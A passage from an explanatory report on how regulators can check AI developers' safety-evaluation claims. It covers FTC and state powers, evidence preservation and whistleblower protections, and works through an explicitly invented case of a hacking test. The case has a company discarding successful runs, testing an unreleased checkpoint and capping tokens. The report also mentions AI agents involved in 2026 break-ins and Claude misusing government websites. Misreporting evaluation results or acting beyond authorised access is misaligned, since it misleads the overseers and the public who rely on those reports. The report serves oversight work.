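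However, a civil investigative demand and the demands of most state attorneys general have to concern a possible violation. The most obvious violation is deception. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

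A developer might discard 20 test runs that include nine successes and report 6 successes in the remaining 100. A bank deciding whether to give the model access to its network could reasonably rely on the reported 6% rate. The FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even though the 100 published runs happened, and it could demand the discarded transcripts to prove the deception. The claim "We tested the released version" could also be deceptive if the company had tested an earlier checkpoint that behaved quite differently.

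The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. This gives developers a reason to keep their logs even if no AI law requires it, since a company that has deleted them may struggle to show that its claim had a basis. Similarly, under section 17508 of California's Business and Professions Code, the state Attorney General can ask for the evidence behind a factual advertising claim within a year of the last time the company made it. A safety report may not count as advertising, but a sentence copied from it onto a product page probably would.

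Consumer law is poorly suited to much of a safety report. Companies write these reports largely for researchers and officials, and few customers choose a chatbot by its score on a biology test. A company can also argue that "the risk is low" is an opinion. Most victims of the 2026 break-ins were not relying on anything that OpenAI or Anthropic had told them. In those cases, the FTC might argue that the testing was unfair. It would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

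If the FTC finds a violation, its order could affect record-keeping more than the original demand. FTC settlements often last 20 years and commonly require the company to keep each specified record for several years. The agency's privacy settlements have also often required regular outside assessments. An order against an AI developer could therefore set a retention period for evaluation logs, which SB 53 does not do, but it would apply only to that developer.

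### The duty to preserve evidence

A company must stop deleting relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation, even if no official has contacted it yet. The instruction to staff, called a litigation hold, suspends the ordinary deletion schedule for anything that might matter to the case, including messages and automatic logs.

On 3 August, attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything on the unreleased model, on past and current tests of advanced hacking, and on staff complaints about testing. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions if the matter went to court. The letter was not a court order, but it would make any later deletion very hard to excuse. Alabama's subpoena turned the request into an instruction 17 days later.

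The penalties for deleting evidence depend largely on intent. In federal civil cases, if a company loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm. The judge can also tell a jury to assume that the missing records were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

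None of this applies to records that a company deleted under an ordinary schedule before it had any reason to expect a case. If OpenAI had been deleting its transcripts after two months and had suspended deletions on 21 July, when it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it would have kept the records from 21 May onward but lost the agent's first message of 12 May. If it had waited for the states' letter to suspend deletions, it would have lost everything before 3 June, including the activity that one of its teams noticed in late May. In fact, OpenAI still had the records of that first message, but no preservation duty can explain why it had kept them until July.

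The duty also covers only records related to the expected case. All 11 categories in the states' letter relate to the intrusion, similar incidents or the safety of testing, so they would not clearly stop OpenAI from deleting the transcripts of an old biology test. After the events of 2026, a leading developer would struggle to argue that it did not expect an investigation of its hacking tests, but it could still make that argument for most other claims in its safety reports.

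### The Midas Project's complaint

The best test of whether authorities act on a developer's ordinary claim to follow its own safety framework came in February 2026, before any of the break-ins became public. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

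From drafts of the framework and messages sent before the release, an investigator could have learned whether staff had always read the passage that way or adopted the reading when it became convenient. The test logs would show how strong the evidence on autonomy was. There is no public sign that the complaint led to a demand for any of these records. California does not usually confirm or deny investigations, so a confidential inquiry is possible. But the known subpoenas followed either reports of harm to chatbot users or attacks on other organizations, which suggests that a well-argued complaint about a published policy is not enough by itself to prompt one.

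### The White House commitments and proposed legislation

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House to strengthen their internal oversight and accept independent auditing. The framework is nonbinding, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific, as Duball reports. An examiner can do little with a promise of "independent auditing" until the company also says which records the auditor may see and how long the company will keep them.

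The FTC has often treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception, even if the company had no duty to make the promise. So it could demand records from a developer that told customers it used independent auditors but denied those auditors the test logs.

According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force announced in early October that developers across the industry must report incidents immediately and fix them. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had misused government websites. Immediate notice would help investigators ask for the right logs before a company deletes them.

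Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI bill in September, but it gives no agency access to records unless Congress passes it. For now, federal investigators have to rely on the same general powers they use against misleading advertisements.

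## Checking one published claim from start to finish

Suppose a company's safety report contains this sentence: "The released model succeeded in 6 of 100 runs, below our threshold of 10%, so risk is low." The test is the hacking exercise from the earlier sections, in which a model has to find a secret string on a locked server. The company ran it in the week of 10 August, released the model in the EU on 1 September, and has signed the whole Code of Practice. In November, an official at the AI Office decides to check the sentence. The company, its report, its records and the official are invented, but the legal powers and the arithmetic are real.

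### Splitting the claim

The sentence contains all four kinds of claim, and each depends on different records.

| Words in the report | Kind of claim | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| "succeeded in 6 of 100 runs" | Result | Transcripts of all runs, grading script, reasons for exclusions |
| "The released model" | Procedure | Hashes of the tested and released weights, test dates |
| "below our threshold of 10%" | Adherence | The safety framework in force on 1 September |
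| "so risk is low" | Judgement | Sign-off, staff objections, records of elicitation |

The 10% threshold could apply to the score or to the model's true success rate, meaning the share of successes in an endless series of runs. The score of 6% is below the threshold. But a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would succeed six times or fewer in 100 runs about 12% of the time, so the score is weak evidence that the true rate is below 10%. If the framework doesn't specify which one applies, the official will want to know how staff interpreted the threshold before they saw the result.

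### Drafting the request

The official bases the request on Article 55 and explains that the Commission wants to assess whether this test met the state of the art.

The obvious thing to ask for is "the transcripts of the 100 runs". That would be a mistake, because the company could comply fully by sending 100 transcripts and never mention any others. The official asks for:

1. the hash of each checkpoint the company tested, the hash of the weights it released on 1 September, and a record of any conversion between them
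2. a list of every run of this test that anyone started on any version of the model between 1 July and 1 September, including runs that crashed or that staff stopped
3. the transcript and score of each run, any later change to a score, and the grading script
4. the reason for each exclusion, its date, and the person who decided on it
5. the prompts, tools and token limits, including those that staff tried and dropped
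6. the framework as it stood on 1 September, and the sign-off with any objections
7. for any record that no longer exists, a description of its contents and an account of who deleted it, when and why.

While waiting, the official can read the company's Model Report. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the report should describe the versions on the market and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with the risks from the "fully elicited" model. It should also include at least five randomly chosen transcripts from the test.

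### Counting the runs

The company's reply lists 120 runs, of which staff excluded 20 as invalid. If the company had listed only 100, it would have risked a fine for a misleading answer, and gaps in the run numbers or the server logs might still have exposed the omission. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the British and American government AI institutes, METR and others, describes checking that every model in a comparison has the same number of runs. If the company's two previous models have 120 runs each and this one has 100, the official should ask why.

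Excluding runs is often legitimate. Dubois and colleagues themselves filtered out empty and incomplete ones. The UK AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) limited each model response to 90 minutes and repeated every run that hit the limit. This rule is easy to defend because it doesn't depend on whether the run succeeded, but it could still bias a result slightly if the model takes longest to respond when it is close to a solution.

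In the invented case, the scores already look suspicious. Of the 15 successes in the 120 runs, nine are among the 20 excluded runs. If the exclusions had nothing to do with success, we would expect about two or three, and nine or more would occur only about once in 22,000 times.

The transcripts show that a tool crashed in 11 of the excluded runs. In the other nine, the model found the string by getting in through a flaw in the server software that the test's designers hadn't planned for, and staff marked these runs as "unintended path".

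The company's argument has some merit, because an unplanned shortcut can make a model look more capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs. Those successes reveal little about hacking ability. But a real attacker could use a flaw in the server software, so the nine runs should count. The score is then 15 of 120, or 12.5%. If the official leaves out the 11 crashed runs, it is 15 of 109, or 13.8%. Both scores are above the threshold.

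If the company had deleted the 20 transcripts and their scores, the official could only calculate that the number of successes was between 6 and 26 of 120, or 5% to 22%. The threshold lies inside that range, so the official could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

### Reading the transcripts

The official also has to check that the grading script scored the runs correctly. Suppose it scored 5% of them wrongly. If the five sample transcripts in the Model Report were chosen at random, the chance that all five were scored correctly would be 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the official would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one error by reading them. For a 95% chance, the official would have to read 59 randomly chosen transcripts.

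That calculation suits a very large collection. If there are only 100 published runs and five have wrong scores, 45 transcripts are enough, because each correct one the official sets aside makes the next slightly more likely to reveal an error. Five transcripts are far too few in either case. Even if 44 of the 100 scores were wrong, five random transcripts would reveal no errors about one time in 20.

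An error rate of 5% could matter here. If the script had marked five successes as failures, the published 6 of 100 should have been 11 of 100.

Real tests can contain far more errors than that. Kirgis and colleagues examined a well-known test of airline customer service agents and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine tasks had a reference answer that conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average score of 13 models, meaning the share of tasks a model solved in all five attempts, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They also cite scoring faults in two other tests that understated a model's performance by 16% and 17%. In a test of dangerous abilities, an understated score is more worrying than an overstated one because it makes a model look safer than it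 is.

Errors can also inflate scores, and careful testers can miss them at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent that came with a public benchmark and had actual test questions among its built-in examples. The researchers discovered this from the logs after they had evaluated the agent.

Even a large sample of the published runs cannot reveal a run that the company left out. The five transcripts in the Model Report are reliable evidence only if the list the company drew them from is complete. The official therefore counts the runs before reading any of them.

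An official checking a single claim has little reason to sample. Reading all 120 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 20 hours, less than three working days. The official could also hide the original scores from whoever reads the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues hid the scores from the AI models that regraded their transcripts, then checked the results by hand.

When there are too many runs to read, Dubois and colleagues suggest first reading those that hit a limit or a tool error, those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and those where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. Keyword searches are less reliable. In their own hacking test, scores were unexpectedly low, partly because models declined to carry out key steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some of these refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways.

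In the invented case, the script scored all the runs correctly. While reading, the official also notes why each of the 94 runs published as failures ended. The model ran out of tokens in 58 runs, refused to continue in nine, and gave up or submitted a wrong answer in 27.

### Checking which version the company tested

The two hashes in the company's reply differ, and no conversion record connects them. The company tested a checkpoint from 10 August, then trained the model for two more weeks before releasing it. The claim that the company tested "the released model" is therefore false, although the test result may be accurate for the earlier checkpoint.

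The last two weeks may have changed little, as the company might reply, but nobody should assume so. The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks from end to end. An official who had read only the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated the newer one.

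If the company had not recorded a hash of the tested checkpoint, the official would have to rely on dates and file names. These could show that the company trained the model further between the test and the release, but they would be weaker evidence than a hash that the company had tested the released version.

### What a re-run can prove

The official now wants to know how the released model performs. The company never ran this test on that model, so its records contain no result. The Commission therefore uses its power under Article 92 to obtain access to the model. Its experts run the test 100 times with the company's original settings, and the model succeeds 11 times.

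Chance could easily explain the difference between 11 successes in 100 runs and 6 in 100. The usual check calculates z, which is the difference between the two success rates divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. Together, the two sets contain 17 successes in 200 runs, or 8.5%. The standard error is √(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/100 + 1/100)), about 3.9 percentage points. The difference is 5 points, so z is about 1.3. Researchers commonly require a z of about 2 before they call a difference real, because chance alone produces one that large less than 5% of the time. Chance produces a z of 1.3 or more, in either direction, about one time in five.

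| First result | Second result | z | Is chance a plausible explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 6 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 2.1 | Barely |
| 60 of 1,000 | 110 of 1,000 | 4.0 | No |
| 6 of 100 | 110 of 1,000 | 1.6 | Yes |

The last row is a problem for a regulator, who can make the re-run as long as the budget allows but cannot add runs to the company's August test. Even an endless re-run with a success rate of 11% would give a z-score of only 1.6 against the company's 6 successes in 100 runs.

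The re-run does not support the company either, because failing to find a difference in a study this small does not show that the two versions are equally capable. Based on these results, the released model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower than the earlier checkpoint's to about 13 points higher.

An official can work out beforehand whether a re-run is worth doing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference between two models. Under the standard equivalent for two separate sets of runs, each set needs about 485 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% rate from an 11% rate. With 100 runs in each, the chance is only about 25%. Both figures apply only if the runs are independent. Ten attempts at each of ten puzzles would provide less information than 100 independent runs, because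 a model may fail all ten attempts at a puzzle for the same reason.

The result claim, "6 of 100 runs", describes events in August, so anyone with the complete original log can settle it by counting them. A re-run can't settle it because it produces new events. Suppose the official ran the August checkpoint a million times and established a true success rate of 11%. A company reporting honestly would still have seen six or fewer successes in 100 runs about 7% of the time. The re-run would show that the published score was a poor guide to the model's ability, without proving that the company had misreported what it saw.

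The threshold is about how often the released model succeeds now, and a re-run is better suited to measuring that. If the model succeeded in 150 of 1,000 runs, its true success rate would almost certainly be above 10%, regardless of what happened in August.

### What the model could have done

The 58 runs that ended at the company's limit of 500,000 tokens suggest weak elicitation. The Commission's experts raise the limit to 5 million, leave everything else unchanged, and run the released model 100 more times. It succeeds 24 times, compared with 11 of 100 under the old limit. For this difference, z is about 2.4, so the larger token budget probably raised the success rate.

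McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They gave up to 12 models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, summarized earlier steps when a run grew too long to process, and let the models submit many answers. Performance rose substantially on several tests, including hacking. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a fixed low limit may understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. They allowed up to 50 million tokens per hacking task, ten times what the experts in the invented case allow.

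Other settings also affect the score, so a company could truthfully publish any of several figures for the same model. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. With different agent software, it solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

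Perfect records would show every prompt, tool and budget the company tried, but not what the model would have done with a method that nobody tried. A success proves that the model can do something, but a model that fails with one method might still succeed with another. The 24 successes therefore suggest a minimum for the model's ability, and a better prompt or some extra training might raise it. McFadyen and colleagues likewise describe their results as a lower bound because they deliberately used simple methods.

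A graph of successes against tokens used can help the official. If the line is still rising at the token limit, the test has measured only part of the model's ability. A flat line is more reassuring but not conclusive, because timeouts or badly managed memory can also stop a model from improving.

The official can judge whether the company made a reasonable effort. The Code defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". A limit that cut off more than half of the published runs is hard to reconcile with that definition, especially if staff knew about it. The log can show whether they knew. For example, it might record that someone tried a higher limit in July, saw the score rise and went back to the lower one.

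### What insiders can reveal

The official found the discarded runs because the company listed them. If the company had left them out and renumbered the rest, the best remaining source might have been someone who worked on the test. That person would not need to copy any transcripts. They could tell the official, "There were 120 runs, and the other 20 are in a folder called August-invalid," which is enough for a precise request.

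The AI Office has had a channel for such messages since late November 2025. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), it accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which they can answer follow-up questions anonymously. This is useful because a first message will rarely contain everything an official needs to identify a record.

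Anonymity protects a source less in a small team. If only four people knew about the 20 runs and the request named the folder, the company would know to look for the source among those four. The official's second item avoids this because its broad wording covers the discarded runs without revealing that anyone mentioned them.

Fewer people have legal protection than can use the tool. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the directive has expressly covered such reports since 2 August 2026, but only for people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can use the tool but probably cannot rely on the directive if the company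 finds out and dismisses them.

The Code offers such an engineer a little more. It lists not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture, and doesn't limit this to people working under EU law. But this is only an example of how a company might meet its commitment, and it gives a dismissed employee no right to compensation.

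Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They must identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. These companies are unlikely to know about discarded runs, but they may notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation.

In California, the engineer is better protected than SB 53's whistleblower section suggests. That section covers only employees in safety roles. The San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments removed contractors, board members and most staff from the bill's protections, disappointing several early supporters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise as a way to protect the public without exposing companies' trade secrets.

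The narrow definition matters most for dangers that break no law. An older provision of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they reasonably believe is a violation, and SB 53 expressly preserves it (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*). SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so any employee can now report one with legal protection, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A junior engineer who believes that leaving out nine successes made the safety report misleading in this way could therefore go to the Attorney General, even if their job has nothing to do with safety.

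If the company retaliates against an employee whom SB 53 covers, the employee must first show that their report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. A court can order temporary relief, such as suspending a dismissal, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

These rules still leave serious gaps. They don't protect contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models. The Institute for Law and AI points out that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost much more. The San Francisco Public Press adds that SB 53 doesn't mention employees' shares. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing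 staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company would have lost all their equity.

An insider's report is also unverified until the official finds the records, because the insider may have misunderstood a legitimate exclusion or have a grudge. If the company has already deleted the 20 transcripts, the report may be the only evidence that they existed.

### Writing the finding

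The official writes a separate finding for each part of the sentence.

- Result: contradicted. The company ran the test 120 times and the model succeeded 15 times. The 100 published runs took place, but the company had no good reason to exclude nine of the successes.
- Procedure: contradicted. The company tested a checkpoint from 10 August and trained the model further before release.
- Adherence: contradicted if the threshold applies to the score, which was at least 12.5%. If the threshold applies to the true rate, the August test cannot settle whether the model was below it.
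- Judgement: not supported by the reasons given. The records do not show that the risk was high, because that also depends on who might misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.

The official should report the re-runs as evidence about the released model, separately from the account of what the company saw in August. The finding should give the number of runs, the settings and the token limit, so that nobody reads 24% as a maximum. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. They also recommend letting companies correct factual errors without giving them influence over the conclusions. Here, the company might produce a conversion record it had overlooked, which would change the second finding.

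A Californian investigator would need the same records but would have different powers to obtain them. The table applies to a company that has signed the Code, is large enough for all of SB 53's duties to apply, and still has its records. If the company has deleted the transcripts and scores, which neither EU nor Californian law clearly forbids, investigators in either place can no longer check the result claim.

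| Claim | EU powers | California powers |
|---|---|---|
| Result: "6 of 100 runs" | Checkable: the Commission can demand the transcripts, scores and grading script | Partly checkable: SB 53 gives no power to demand logs, so the Attorney General needs a subpoena and, if the company refuses, a court order |
| Procedure: "the released model" | Checkable: the Commission can demand the hashes and, if necessary, obtain access to the weights | Partly checkable: a subpoena can cover hashes and test dates, but no state office has an express power to test the model |
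| Adherence: "below our threshold of 10%" | Partly checkable: the AI Office receives each dated version of the framework, but the wording may not show how to apply the threshold | Partly checkable: the framework is public and binding, but the state needs a subpoena for the test records, and the wording may be unclear |
| Judgement: "risk is low" | Partly checkable: the company must give the AI Office its reasons and assumptions, but no record shows what untried methods would achieve | Not checkable: the state can investigate whether the statement was reasonable and in good faith, but that does not establish whether it was true |
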